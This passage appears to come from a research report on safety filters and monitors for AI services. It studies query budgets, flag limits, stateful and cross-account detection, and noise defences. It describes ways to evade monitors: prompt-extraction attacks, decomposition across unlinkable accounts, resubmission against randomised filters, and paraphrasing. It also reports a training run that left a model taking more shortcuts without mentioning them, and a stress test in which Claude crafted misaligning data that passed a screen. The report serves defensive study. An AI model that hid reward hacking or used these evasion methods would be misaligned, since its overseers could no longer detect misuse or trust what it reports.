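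Of the nine configurations, one had no defence, six had a single defence, and two combined several. Four of the single defences relied on the model to protect itself, for example by following a rule never to reveal credentials. A fifth used fixed patterns and a separate language-model classifier to screen requests before they reached the model. The sixth used ordinary code to block any reply that contained text from the standing instructions.

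In a first run of 25 rounds, most of the defences leaked only a little. In longer runs, everything except the output check and the full combination that included it reached near-complete disclosure:

| Defence | Round of near-complete disclosure | Approximate attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Screening of requests | 39 | 390 |
| Security rules in the instructions | 49 | 490 |
| Markers around the user's text | 84 | 840 |
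| Instructions ranked by priority | 247 | 2,470 |
| Security rules at both ends of the instructions | 277 | 2,770 |
| Output check, alone or with all the others | never in 500 | none in 5,000 |

Deep and colleagues conclude that a model can't be trusted to enforce its own security policy. But placing a filter outside the model didn't make the filter robust, since the first defence to fail was the request screen, which was separate from the model under attack.

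The order in which the defences failed may also be mostly luck, since the table gives only one long run for each. If five defences all had the same constant chance of breaking in each round, the last to break would still survive at least seven times as long as the first about three-quarters of the time. The actual ratio was 277 to 39, or about seven.

The researchers also describe a long period of probing followed by a sudden breakthrough. Independent attempts with a small chance of success would produce the same pattern, so it doesn't by itself show that the attacker was learning. The leak rate is better evidence. Against the defence with security rules at both ends, one of 250 attempts (0.4%) leaked something in the 25-round run, compared with 3.8% of attempts over 277 rounds. If the attempts were independent, with the same 3.8% chance of a leak, the short run should have produced about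 ten. The attacker was therefore probably improving, although many of the leaks were only fragments of the instructions.

The defences that relied on the model worked better in combination than alone. When the researchers combined every defence except the output check, 23 of 5,000 attempts leaked something. The worst leak scored 0.1, and each exposed secret counted for 0.3, so the scoring detected no complete secret in any of the attempts.

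### Why the output check held

Three further runs of 5,000 attempts targeted the output check alone, and three more targeted it in combination with the other defences. None of the six runs produced a leak. The paper reports a total of 15,000 attempts, although six runs of that size would make 30,000.

Like the payment rule described earlier, this fixed check had such a narrow task that it missed no leaks, as the researchers defined them. It only checked whether a reply contained certain strings of characters. An attacker could persuade the model to reveal a secret, but no wording could make the code miss a string that was in the reply.

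The researchers also measured leaks by looking for matching text, so a reply that revealed a secret in altered form could get past the filter without being counted as a leak. A result of zero was therefore almost guaranteed as long as the code worked. Deep and colleagues acknowledge that both the filter and the scoring miss reworded or encoded leaks. Such leaks also didn't raise the score the attacker used to improve, so thousands more attempts would not have helped.

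Most safety classifiers have a harder task than detecting an access token, which has one exact spelling that a developer can list. A classifier for text that could help someone build a weapon has to judge meaning, because there is no list of every sentence that could help.

### When an AI model makes the attempts

Training can push a model toward behavior that a monitor misses, as it did in Wong and colleagues' programming experiment. In a recent example from Google, training penalized what a model wrote in its reasoning, the working notes it produces before an answer.

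*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts (earning the reward without doing the task as intended) accidentally applied to the model's reasoning. During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less common in the reasoning, while features associated with shortcuts became 26% more common in the solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. These figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

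The miss rate of a monitor that relies on the model to mention its shortcuts therefore more than tripled. The number of missed shortcuts probably grew even more. If shortcuts became 26% more common overall, as the features associated with them did, then unmentioned shortcuts became about four times as common, while mentioned ones fell by only about 10%. A developer who watched only the reasoning would have seen far fewer suspicious words and might have concluded that the problem was shrinking.

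For comparison, Google also did a similar run in which the training process no longer had access to the reasoning. The model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. It also went through training, so the penalty, not the number of attempts alone, probably caused the change. This was a small run, separate from any production model, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere.

*Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso and colleagues, October 2026) describes an Anthropic stress test in which researchers told Claude to write training data that would pass a safety screen but make a small research model misaligned. Claude could practise against the screen, and it succeeded after enough attempts, mostly with fiction and role-play.

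This result shows that a capable model can defeat a screen through repeated attempts, but it is less clear how much of the success came from learning. Claude's reliance on a few styles suggests that it found a weak spot in the screen. However, stories were also the weak point of Kramár and colleagues' probe, even without feedback. Many safety classifiers may therefore be weak on fiction, and a model could exploit this without learning much about the particular screen it faces.

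Training against a monitor doesn't always lead to evasion. The AI safety research organisation FAR.AI reported evidence in 2026 that training with a lie detector can make a model more honest. A model penalised for detected lies can avoid the penalty by not lying or by lying in ways the detector misses. Which of these it learns depends partly on which one training finds first and which earns more reward. Honesty avoids the penalty more reliably if the detector's errors are rare or, like those of Wong and colleagues' artificial monitors, have no pattern the model can exploit.

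## Limits on the number of attempts

A developer who can't reduce a monitor's miss rate much can still limit how many times anyone may try to get past it. This limit, called a query budget, is the number of attempts a service allows before it stops answering or replaces the monitor.

### Setting the budget

For independent retries, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is at most N·p. The developer therefore chooses the largest risk they will tolerate and divides it by p:

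N ≤ tolerated risk / p

If p is 1 in 10,000 and the developer tolerates a 1% chance of success, the budget is 100 attempts.

In practice, the limit will usually have to be lower than 100 attempts. The developer doesn't know exactly what p is, the chance that a single attempt succeeds. If 10,000 test attempts all fail, that only rules out values above about 0.03%, and a p of 0.03% would allow 33 attempts. Submitters can also choose which harmful request to make, so p has to be the value for the easiest request that matters, not the average. The 1% risk is also for a single submitter. If p is 0.01% and 500 people each use all 100 attempts, about five of them will succeed. To keep the chance that anyone succeeds below 1%, p would have to be below about 1 in 5 million.

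A cap of 100 requests would also make a chat service useless to honest users, who may send thousands. The obvious fix is to count only flagged requests toward the cap.

### Counting flags instead of requests

Suppose a service removes a user at the B-th flag. Someone who sends only harmful inputs gets a flag for every failure, so they get at most B attempts and succeed with probability at most B·p. A flag limit would also have hampered the UK AI Security Institute's automated search, which triggered many flags.

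Harmless questions that a submitter asks to learn about the monitor count against the limit only if the monitor flags them. But the limit still rules out most of the 2^t histories that t answers would otherwise allow. Before the last submission, the user can have received at most B − 1 flags, and i flags can fall among t answers in C(t, i) ways, where C(t, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from t. This gives:

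Pr(final input passes) ≤ p · [C(t, 0) + C(t, 1) + … + C(t, B − 1)]

As in the earlier bounds of this kind, p is the largest share of possible monitors that any one harmful input would pass. Dwork and colleagues used the same count for SparseValidate, with failed checks in place of flags.

For t = 1,000 and B = 3, the sum is 1 + 1,000 + 499,500 = 500,501, so if p is one in a million, the submitter's chance is at most about 50%. With B = 1 there is only one possible history, in which the monitor allowed everything, so the bound stays at one in a million however many questions the submitter asks.

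A service that limits flags should also hide its scores, because a submitter who can see them could learn a lot without being flagged.

### What a flag limit costs honest users

Honest users also get flagged. If errors are independent and the false flag rate is 0.05%, a user who sends 1,000 requests receives 0.5 false flags on average, and one who sends 10,000 receives five. That rate is about the share of real traffic that Anthropic's most recently tested classifier refused. For each limit, the table shows the share of honest users who would reach it and the protection it gives, again with p at one in a million.

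| Removal at | Upper bound on success after 1,000 answers | Honest users removed after 1,000 requests | Honest users removed after 10,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| First flag | 0.0001% | 39% | 99% |
| Second flag | 0.1% | 9% | 96% |
| Third flag | 50% | 1.4% | 88% |
| Fourth flag | no guarantee | 0.2% | 73% |
| Tenth flag | no guarantee | practically none | 3% |

None of the limits in the table is satisfactory. Those that give a useful guarantee would remove nearly every regular user within about a year, since someone who sends 30 requests a day reaches 10,000 requests in about 11 months.

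If each account's flag count reset to zero after every 1,000 requests, about 13% of honest users would lose their accounts at the third flag over 10,000 requests, instead of 88%. But a patient attacker could then collect two flags in every block of 1,000 requests without ever losing the account.

Real errors are probably not independent. A toxicology student asks about poisons every week, while most people never do. Suppose 1% of users have a false flag rate of 5% and everyone else has a rate of zero. The average is still 0.05%, but removing users at their third flag now removes about 1% of them after 1,000 requests each and no more after 10,000. Far fewer people lose their accounts, but nearly all who do have a legitimate reason to ask about a sensitive subject.

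### Slowing, review and removal

Removing the account is the harshest response to repeated flags. A service can also make the user wait. Suppose the first flag triggers a one-minute pause and each later flag doubles the pause. An honest user who got five false flags over 10,000 requests would wait 31 minutes, while an attacker would need about two years to get through 20 failures on one account. But accounts can wait in parallel, so an attacker with 1,000 accounts could make 10,000 failed attempts in about 17 hours.

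Human review avoids some wrongful removals, but the workload is large. Imagine a million users, 100 of them attackers, who have each sent 1,000 requests. At a 0.05% false flag rate, about 14,400 honest users reach a third flag. Reviewers would have to read roughly 14,500 accounts to find the attackers, assuming all 100 attackers reached the limit. Leaving these accounts open during review lets the attackers keep trying, while suspending the accounts locks out mostly innocent people.

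Li, Shan and colleagues (2020), in *Blacklight*, considered similar options for a service that classifies images. They decided against bans because a wrongly flagged user would lose access, while attackers could continue from other accounts. They also considered returning misleading answers to suspected attackers, but this takes more computing and the service might return a correct answer by chance. Their system instead rejects each suspicious query and leaves the account open. Honest users can tolerate this, but it works only if the system recognises most of the attacker's queries.

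### Searching the history for similar attempts

Stateful detection compares the submissions themselves, whereas flag counts use only the filter's verdicts. It searches a stored history for inputs that resemble each other, because someone who probes a classifier usually sends many variants of the same input. Researchers first developed it for image classifiers, where an attacker makes small changes to a picture until the classifier mislabels it.

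Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, trained a small network to turn each image into 256 numbers, so that similar images get similar numbers. The system compares every new query with the 50 most similar earlier queries from the same user. If the average distance is below a threshold, it reports an attack and the service closes the account. They set the threshold to flag 0.1% of ordinary training images.

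The attacker loses an account with each detection, so the number of detections measures how many accounts an attack uses up. Two standard attacks triggered 288 and 6,377 detections on average before producing one mislabelled image. Chen and colleagues then designed attacks that disguise the similarity between queries. The best of these still triggered 97 detections and succeeded 76% of the time. Another attack, which relied partly on a substitute model, triggered only 82 but succeeded 14% of the time at an easier task.

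They also estimated the cost for an attacker who has one account and somehow knows exactly which query would trigger a detection. If the service stores the last 10,000 queries, the attacker can submit random images whenever necessary to push the old queries out of the history. At Google's prices at the time, these extra queries raised the cost of one mislabelled image from about $20 to about $1,500. If the service instead stores every query for 100 hours, the attack takes more than a year.

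A ban also gives the attacker information, because its timing depends on what the detector found suspicious. Chen and colleagues calculated that an attacker could learn about 5.6 bits from each lost account. A service can reduce this by delaying bans, for example until the user's number of queries reaches the next power of two. A user who sends up to about a million queries can then be banned at only 21 possible points, so the timing reveals at most 4.4 bits. However, the delay lets the attacker make up to twice as many queries from each account.

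### From single accounts to everyone's queries

Chen and colleagues' system keeps a separate history for each user and clears it after a detection. Li and colleagues found that attackers who carried on with new accounts succeeded 78% to 100% of the time, and that the detector recognised less than 2% of their queries.

Blacklight instead searches the queries of all users together. To make this fast, it cuts each image into short overlapping strips, converts each strip into a code that is hard to reverse, and keeps 50 of the codes as a fingerprint. If two images share more than 25 codes, Blacklight treats the newer one as part of an attack. In most tests it detected an attack within two to seven queries. No attacker who kept going succeeded within 100,000 queries. Blacklight regularly deletes its history to save space, so an attacker could make a little progress after each deletion. With daily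 deletions, the fastest such attack would have taken about three years.

These results did not hold up against attackers who adapted to the defence, as the title of *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023) indicates. An adaptive attacker generally finds out how different two queries must be to look unrelated, then varies the queries by that much. Lee, Fang and Chang found a way past Blacklight that needs little probing (*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, 2026). It exploits the difference between how similar queries really are and the quick estimate that fingerprints provide.

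### Detection against false alarms

A detector can respond to more varied queries by counting more distant inputs as similar, but it then flags more harmless ones. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, put this trade-off into a theorem. Let M be the average distance between two harmless inputs, and let K be the ratio between the most and the least that the detector's similarity measure can stretch a distance. Then:

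detection rate ≤ Pr( size of the attacker's variation ≤ K·M / (1 − false flag rate) )

This limit on detection falls as the attacker varies the queries more, and rises with the false flag rate. But the theorem is too loose for choosing a threshold. Raising the false flag rate from 0 to 1% changes the right-hand side of the inequality by only about 1%, while the actual harm from false flags can be much greater.

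In experiments on a million images, catching more attack queries always meant more false flags, and this trade-off worsened as the queries varied more. But Hooda and colleagues found that widely spaced queries also gave the attacker a poorer estimate of which change to make next, so attackers who vary their queries more to avoid detection learn less from each answer.

The false flag rate is for comparing two harmless inputs, but a real service compares each query with its whole history. If two unrelated queries look similar one time in a million, a new query has a 63% chance of matching at least one query in a history of a million independent queries. A search across all users therefore needs a much stricter definition of similarity than a search within one account.

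Honest users also send similar inputs on purpose. Lee and colleagues tested Blacklight on attack queries mixed with ordinary photographs and stills from fixed cameras, which closely resemble one another. On larger images, Blacklight's recommended settings caught 91% of attack queries on average, with a reported false positive rate of 42%. The paper defines that rate in two incompatible ways, so the number is only a rough guide. Settings that brought the false positive rate to zero also lowered detection to 54%.

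Their own method adds a second check, which tests whether each of the classifier's scores over a run of similar images depends on earlier ones, as happens when someone is searching for a weakness. Scores for camera stills mostly vary without a pattern. The second check raised detection to 100% on the same images, with a false positive rate of 6%.

The same idea might help a language-model service distinguish a programmer who sends 200 versions of one file from an attacker who sends 200 versions of one harmful request. But a request can be reworded in many more ways than an image's pixels can be changed, because a paraphrase can share almost no words with the original, so success on images is weak evidence that the idea would work on text.

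### Monitoring across accounts

Every limit so far assumes that the service knows which attempts come from the same attacker. An attacker with m accounts can collect B flags on each. If the service removes accounts at the first flag, an attacker with three accounts has as much opportunity to learn as an attacker with one account would have if the service removed accounts at the third flag. The bound in the earlier example then rises from 0.0001% to 50%.

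Real attackers do spread their work out. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 case in which attackers used Claude Code against about thirty targets and split the operation into small tasks that looked innocent. Anthropic later identified the misuse by combining evidence from separate sessions.

Brown and colleagues built a monitor that does this while requests are still coming in:

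1. An ordinary monitor gives each request a suspicion score.
2. The system converts the conversation into numbers that represent its meaning, and adds it to a cluster of similar conversations from any account.
3. If a request looks fairly suspicious, or its cluster has collected enough moderately suspicious conversations, a language model reads the most suspicious ones together and decides whether to refuse the request.

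Most requests never reach the third step, so about 99% of traffic is barely delayed. In simulated traffic with 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, the monitor caught 65.8% of attack campaigns, compared with 55% for an ordinary monitor. Both wrongly flagged 1.47% of harmless conversations, so a user with 100 such conversations could expect one or two wrongful refusals. The monitor's advantage shrinks when the volume of harmless traffic is very large, as it would be on a commercial service.

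Six testers then attacked the monitor for two months, with full access to its workings and more than 1,100 user IDs. They found that renaming files or changing vocabulary could scatter one attack over several clusters and delay its detection. The researchers changed the design to reduce this. The testers also found, unexpectedly, that the monitor became more likely to flag ordinary jailbreaks as related attempts accumulated, because people reused variants of the same attack even when they switched accounts. A limit on attempts has to detect this behaviour, so monitoring across accounts can restore part of the protection that extra accounts remove.

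### When nothing links the accounts

Similarity is only indirect evidence that two accounts belong to the same person. In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ask what a service can do when similarity is the best evidence it has. In the attacks they study, an attacker splits a harmful task into individually permissible requests, sends them from accounts that the service can't connect, and combines the answers elsewhere. An attack succeeds if the attacker gets an answer to every request. The attack success rate differs from a classifier's miss rate because the service should allow each request, so none of them counts as a miss.

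Honest users ask for the same pieces for their own reasons, and blocking a piece denies it to them as well. Sun and colleagues prove how low a perfectly informed defender can push attack success for a given amount of such denial. The defender has unlimited computing power and knows exactly what each request provides, but doesn't know who will combine the answers. The theorem assumes that:

- given everything the service can see, the attacker's request for a piece is indistinguishable from honest requests for it, including after any number of blocks;
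- honest users and attackers both retry until the service allows the request or has blocked it R times;
- honest requests arrive at a steady rate;
- different tasks don't share pieces, and there is no other way to complete a task.

Let β be the share of honest requests for these pieces that the service blocks, counting retries. For each task, take the piece that honest users ask for least, as a share of all the pieces they ask for, and call the sum of these shares d. The lowest achievable attack success, for whichever task is easiest to complete, is then:

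lowest attack success = max{ 0, 1 − β / ( d·[R − (R − 1)·β] ) }

With d = 0.1 and β = 1%, this is 90% if everyone has one try and 98% if everyone has five.

The formula comes from the service's best strategy. With some probability x, the service blocks the least-requested piece of every task for everyone, and otherwise it allows everything. Every task then fails with probability x. To stop an attacker who tries R times, the service also has to block the honest users of that piece R times. Out of every 1 + (R − 1)·d·x honest requests, it blocks R·d·x. Setting the blocked share equal to β and solving for x gives the formula.

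How much retries hurt the defender depends on how one counts refusals of honest requests. If five refusals of the same request count as one denial, the lowest attack success is 1 − f/d, where f is the share of honest users' requests that never get through. With f at 1% and d at 0.1, this is 90% for any number of tries. Retries therefore make the defender's position worse only if each refusal adds to the harm. This seems partly true, since a user who asks five times and gets nothing has lost more time than one who asked once.

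The assumption that honest users and attackers are equally persistent is also doubtful. Honest users may give up sooner, in which case persistence is a sign of an attack. But the service can use that sign only if it can tell that the attempts come from the same person, and an attacker can make each one from a new account.

How well a service can block attackers also depends on whether honest users keep their accounts. In one of Sun and colleagues' scenarios, the honest requests for each piece come from a stable, recognisable group, while attackers always appear as newcomers. Blocking newcomers then stops every one-try attack and denies about 0.8% of honest requests for the pieces. If honest users also appear as newcomers each time, stopping these attacks means denying 17.5%. Retries help attackers even when the honest group is stable. If the service may deny 1% of honest requests, attack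 success rises from zero with one try to 37% with two and 92% with 16.

### Learning which accounts and wordings get through

The theorem covers attackers who retry without adapting. Sun and colleagues also simulated attackers who could choose among several combinations of wording and account type and saw only whether the service allowed or blocked each request. Across 3,072 simulated settings, median attack success was 47.2% for an attacker who used one fixed combination and 99.4% for one who learned from the service's responses. An attacker who knew each combination's true chance of success from the start would have reached 99.8%.

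This comes close to the comparison that most tests with adaptive attackers lack, because both attackers had the same number of tries per piece during the evaluation. However, the attacker that learned had extra practice beforehand, and the simulated service did not change in response. The size of the gain also depends on which fixed combination the other attacker used, since an attacker that started with the best combination would gain nothing from learning.

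Sun and colleagues also tested actual defences on 91 synthetic programming tasks, allowing each defence to block at most 1% of honest requests for the same pieces and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. On new kinds of task with many honest requests for each piece, every defence that stayed within these limits let at least 99% of attacks succeed on the first try and all of them by the second. With few such requests, 40% of attacks succeeded against the best defence on the first try and 84% within five tries.

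One of the defences was an adaptation of Brown and colleagues' monitor, and it stopped nothing within the limits. This doesn't contradict their result, because their harmless traffic was ordinary programming and web browsing, which made similar requests from several accounts suspicious. Sun and colleagues matched every piece of an attack with at least ten similar honest requests, and they used a small language model as the judge. The usefulness of monitoring across accounts depends largely on how often honest users of a real service ask for the same pieces as attackers, which nobody has published.

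### Making identities cost something

A service can avoid the theorem's assumptions by getting better evidence of who is behind an account or making each new account expensive. Sun and colleagues list payment, reputation, reliable identity links and rate limits among the possible measures. Chen and colleagues also suggest tying accounts to a credit card or phone number.

The effect of price is easy to estimate for independent attempts. An even chance of success takes about 0.69/p failed attempts, so if removal comes at the B-th flag, the attacker needs:

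accounts for an even chance of success ≈ 0.69 / (B·p)

With p at 1 in 1,000 and removal at the third flag, this is about 230 accounts. At a hypothetical $1 each, they would cost $230, which would deter almost nobody. At $100 each, they would cost $23,000. A better filter that made p ten times smaller would make the attack ten times as expensive at either price.

The calculation is less reassuring when attackers learn, because once they have found a reliable method, they need very few accounts for each later success. They can also share the method with people who have never been flagged. A high account price therefore delays the first success much more than later ones, unless the developer notices the first success and changes the filter.

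Identity checks also burden honest users. Some can't provide a credit card or official document, and others don't want a company to connect their name with their questions. A developer could ask for stronger proof only from users who want the most sensitive capabilities. This would spare most users and put the checks where a single successful attempt does the most harm.

Linking attempts is much easier when the submitter is an AI agent inside the developer's own systems, because the developer knows which model made each attempt and can count flags across all of its sessions, whatever the agent does. A limit is harder to enforce, though. If the developer ends a session after three flags, the agent loses what it learned in that session unless it left notes, but the next session starts with the same model and tendencies. During training, the equivalent of removing a submitter would be to stop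 the run after a handful of flags. Wong and colleagues' experiment involved about 100,000 attempts per run, so even a monitor with a false flag rate of 0.05% would flag about 50 harmless responses before the end.

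## Adding random noise to the filter

Limits on attempts fail when a service can't tell which accounts belong together. Random noise doesn't have this problem, because it makes each answer less informative no matter who asks. But noise can also turn a correct flag into a pass, and a single pass is enough for many submitters.

### Three places to add noise

Input noise changes the submission slightly before the classifier reads it, for instance by shifting the brightness of each pixel in an image or replacing a few words of a request with synonyms. The submitter then doesn't know which exact input the score belongs to. Score noise changes the number the classifier computes, which hides small differences between scores. Decision noise changes the verdict, for example by reversing 1% of verdicts at random, so no single verdict is fully reliable.

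If the service adds noise to the score after comparing it with the threshold, the verdicts don't change. If it adds the noise before the comparison, some verdicts change, mostly for inputs near the threshold. With normally distributed noise, a harmful input that scores three standard deviations above the threshold passes 0.13% of the time, and one that scores one standard deviation above it passes 16% of the time. Adding noise before the comparison hides the exact position of the threshold, but a submitter who finds an input one standard deviation above it has about an even chance of getting it through within four tries.

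Reversing verdicts at random makes a classifier flag more harmless requests and pass more harmful ones. If a classifier with a false flag rate of 0.05% reverses 1% of its verdicts, the rate rises to about 1.05%, and even the most obviously harmful request passes 1% of the time. The service could avoid these random passes by adding only random flags, but a submitter could identify most of those flags by sending the same input again.

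### Why noise slows a search

A score-based search makes a small change to an input, compares the new score with the old one, and keeps the change if the score fell. Suppose a change lowers the score by 0.001, and the service adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to every score it returns. The difference between two noisy scores then has a standard deviation of about 0.014, so the comparison is wrong 47% of the time. The search becomes almost random, even though the noise changes each score only slightly.

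Aithal and Li (2021), in *Mitigating Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Output Noise Perturbation*, added noise to the scores of image classifiers. On ImageNet, nine attacks succeeded 76% to 100% of the time without noise and at most 2% of the time with noise of standard deviation 0.01, which caused no noticeable loss of accuracy. But the attacks used their default settings, and some compared nearly identical images.

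Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, studied input noise and found that its effect depends on the attacker's step size. Let ν be the size of the noise and μ the size of the attacker's change. Their upper limit on the number of queries an attacker needs is proportional to:

(ν/μ + 0.71)²

This limit is about six times as high as it is without noise when ν and μ are equal, and about 230 times as high when the noise is ten times larger. Attackers can therefore respond by taking bigger steps. In one test where the two sizes were equal, the noise stopped almost no attacks. But attackers can't keep increasing the step size, because very large steps give a poorer estimate of which direction to go.

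The formula is of limited use to a defender. *Dashed Line Defense* (Fu, Guo and Luo, 2026) points out that the analysis gives upper limits on the number of queries an attacker needs, while a defender needs lower limits. A good attacker might need far fewer queries than the upper limit. The defense may also work less well for text, because changing one word can alter a score much more than slightly changing some pixels. If the ratio of noise to step size matters for language filters too, they would need more noise for the same effect.

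More noise also causes more mistakes on ordinary inputs. Byun, Go and Kim (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise*, found that accuracy on CIFAR-10 dropped from 91.3% without noise to 90.6% at a noise level of 0.01 and 87.6% at 0.02. Qin and colleagues reduced this loss by training the classifier further on noisy images. Before this training, one of their models dropped from 96.6% accuracy without noise to 93.6% at a noise level of 0.02. Afterward, it still reached 92.4% at 0.05.

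### Averaging repeated answers

An attacker can also send the same input many times and average the scores. If the noise is independent each time and has a standard deviation of σ, the average of N scores has a standard deviation of σ/√N. For a change that lowers the true score by Δ, getting the direction right 95% of the time takes about this many repeats of each input:

N ≈ 5.4 · (σ/Δ)²

With σ = 0.01 and Δ = 0.001, the attacker needs about 540 repeats. If they can find a change that lowers the score by 0.01, five or six are enough.

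Qin and colleagues tested averaging on ImageNet with a budget of 10,000 queries. Averaging ten answers at a time raised the success rate of one strong attack from 65% to 83%. Another attack's rate fell from 24% to 22%, probably because the repeats left too few queries for further steps.

Averaging is less exact when the noise is added to the input. Byun and colleagues explain that the average score of many noisy copies can differ from the score of the original. If the score were the sum of the squared pixel values, for example, a completely black image would score zero but nearly every noisy copy would score above zero, so the average would stay above zero. This may not matter much to the attacker, because the filter scores a noisy copy on every attempt, and the average over noisy copies may therefore predict the chance of passing better than the original's exact score.

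Repeating a query works especially well if the noise can take only a few values. Fu and colleagues analyse a defence that randomly returns one of two altered scores. If both are equally likely, an attacker sees both after three queries on average (the paper says five). The higher one always rises and falls with the true score, so the attacker can use it to guide the search.

### Distortions that don't average out

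An attacker can remove random noise by repeating a query and averaging the scores, but this doesn't remove a fixed distortion. Fu and colleagues therefore recommend a deterministic version of their defence, in which the returned score rises with the true score in some narrow bands and falls in others. Repeating a query returns the same score, and the attacker can't easily tell which kind of band an input is in.

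In *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026) compared several kinds of noise and distortion. Their own method calculates a fixed distortion that makes the most promising search direction look different from the true one. The table shows how often one strong attack succeeded within 1,000 queries per image against a small classifier.

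| What the service returns | Attack success | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|
| Exact scores | 99.4% | none |
| Scores for a noisy copy of the input | 80.5% | 1 point |
| Scores with added noise | 64.1% | 0.6 points |
| Scores rescaled by a random factor | 47.3% | none |
| Scores with a fixed wave-shaped distortion | 43.4% | 0.1 points |
| Scores with Javeri and colleagues' distortion | 30.7% | none |

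The fixed distortions did best here, but an attacker who knows about a distortion may be able to reverse it. Fu and colleagues tested an older design that makes the score appear to rise whenever it falls, except for occasional jumps. One model still classified 79.9% of images correctly after an ordinary attack, but only 17.5% after an attack that switched direction whenever it got stuck.

Javeri and colleagues also tried attacks adapted to the defences on a larger model. The better of two adapted attacks succeeded 30.1% of the time against their method, compared with 36.2% against random rescaling and 40.5% against the wave-shaped distortion. But an ordinary attack on the same model succeeded 33.8% of the time against their method, so the method's advantage may be smaller than the adapted attacks suggest. The method also makes each query take about 15% longer and distorts the scores more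 than the alternatives do, which matters to honest users who rely on those scores.

These fixed distortions all leave the verdict unchanged, so they do nothing against an attacker who uses only verdicts. They also can't be applied to a chat service that shows users a refusal but no score.

### Asking again until the filter errs

When a service returns only verdicts, noise has an effect only if it changes some of them. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, showed that changing verdicts at random helps anyone willing to resubmit the same input. With fresh randomness each time, identical submissions are independent attempts, so the submitter doesn't have to learn anything from earlier verdicts. If a filter catches a particular harmful input 99% of the time, the chance that it lets the input through at least once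 in 100 submissions is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

If the service draws the noise once and reuses it for every submission, the verdict on a given input never changes, so the chance of a pass stays at 1% no matter how often someone resubmits it. Fixed noise is worse only for an input that the filter misses, because that input then passes every time.

Lucas and colleagues measured this effect on randomised smoothing, a defence that classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a majority vote. They classified 100,000 noisy copies of each test image and grouped the results into votes of different sizes. The more often an attacker could resubmit an image, the worse the random version performed compared with one that always used the same noise. This happened even with 100 copies per vote, the number used in the original defence.

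Voting over more noisy copies helps much more with clear cases than with borderline ones. If a filter flags 70% of the noisy copies of a harmful input, a majority vote over 101 copies lets the input through about once in 80,000 submissions. If it flags 60% of them, the vote lets the input through 2.1% of the time, so an attacker who submits it 100 times has an 88% chance of getting it through at least once. The service has to run the classifier 101 times for each request.

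Many language models are already this inconsistent without added noise. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four small, openly available models. When the models chose their words at random, as they usually do, 13% to 24% of the requests got different outcomes over five tries, such as a refusal on one and a partial answer on another. When the models always chose the most likely word, 5% to 12% still did, because of small numerical differences between runs and inconsistent grading. The study tested the models' own refusals, but a language model acting as a filter could vary in the same way.

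### How much protection fixed noise loses

Reusing the same noise may make it easier for attackers to find inputs that get past a filter. Lucas and colleagues also tested DiffPure, a defence that adds noise to an image and then uses an image-generating model to remove the noise along with any malicious changes. Robust accuracy, the share of images that the system still classifies correctly under attack, was 88% with fresh noise each time and 67% with the same noise every time. Alternating between two noise patterns raised it to 83%, and three patterns did as well as fresh noise.

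Three repeating patterns provide little randomness, and an attacker who knew about them could test each change against all three. The quick recovery therefore suggests that the changing answers disrupted this attack, and an attack designed for them might have done better. For two other defences, including smoothing with at least five copies, fresh and fixed noise gave nearly the same robust accuracy. Lucas and colleagues recommend avoiding randomness where possible, partly because randomness makes it hard to tell whether a defence is strong or the test was weak.

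### Why noise works better for data than for verdicts

This advice and the theorem of Cohen and colleagues concern different kinds of failure, though they seem to conflict. The theorem is that a mechanism needs randomness to answer many adaptive queries from an analyst with unlimited computing power. In data analysis, an answer can be slightly wrong without doing harm, and such small errors stop the analyst from learning the details of the sample.

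A verdict is either right or wrong, so noise that changes it can let a harmful request through. One pass is enough to give the submitter the answer, even after 99 flags. Noise in a returned score only hides information, so a service that wants to use noise can decide from the exact score and add noise only to the score it shows. The verdict still reveals some information, but the service can't hide that without sometimes giving a wrong verdict.

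### Secret noise computed from the input

A service can avoid the problem of identical retries by computing the noise from the text of the request and a secret key, using a function whose output looks random to anyone without the key. The same request then always gets the same noise and the same verdict, but an outsider can't predict the noise for a new request.

*ADS-C* (Ullah and Khojasteh, 2026) uses a similar idea to stop people from training a copy of a classifier on its scores. The distortion depends only on the input and on hidden models, so an attacker who repeats a query gets the same answer and can't average the distortion away. One version also deliberately returns some wrong labels, which stay the same each time the input is sent. In a safety filter, such permanent errors would mean that honest users couldn't get past a false flag by resending their request, and that anyone could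 reuse a harmful request that had passed.

The submitter can get around this protection by changing a single character, because the function then produces unrelated noise. If the noise lets a harmful input through 1% of the time, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 100 variants passes, the same as for 100 identical retries against fresh noise. A submitter who sees scores can also average out the noise over hundreds of trivial variants. The service could ignore capitalization, spaces and punctuation when it computes the noise, but a language model can easily write thousands of paraphrases.

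The service could also compute the noise from the meaning of a request, so that similar requests get the same noise. But the noise then cancels out when a submitter compares two similar requests. If both scores are 0.02 too high, the difference between them is still correct. If the noise affects the verdict, the service must therefore either give every variant a new chance to pass or leave comparisons between similar requests accurate. If the noise affects only the returned scores, the service can use different noise for every variant, because that noise never turns a flag into a pass.

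### Coarser, delayed or withheld answers

A service can also make its answers less informative without randomness. The mildest option is to round the scores. Aithal and Li found that two attacks on CIFAR-10 still succeeded at least 97% of the time even with scores rounded to as few as four values. This is surprising, since most small changes to an image should leave such a coarse score unchanged. The result may depend on how they did the rounding.

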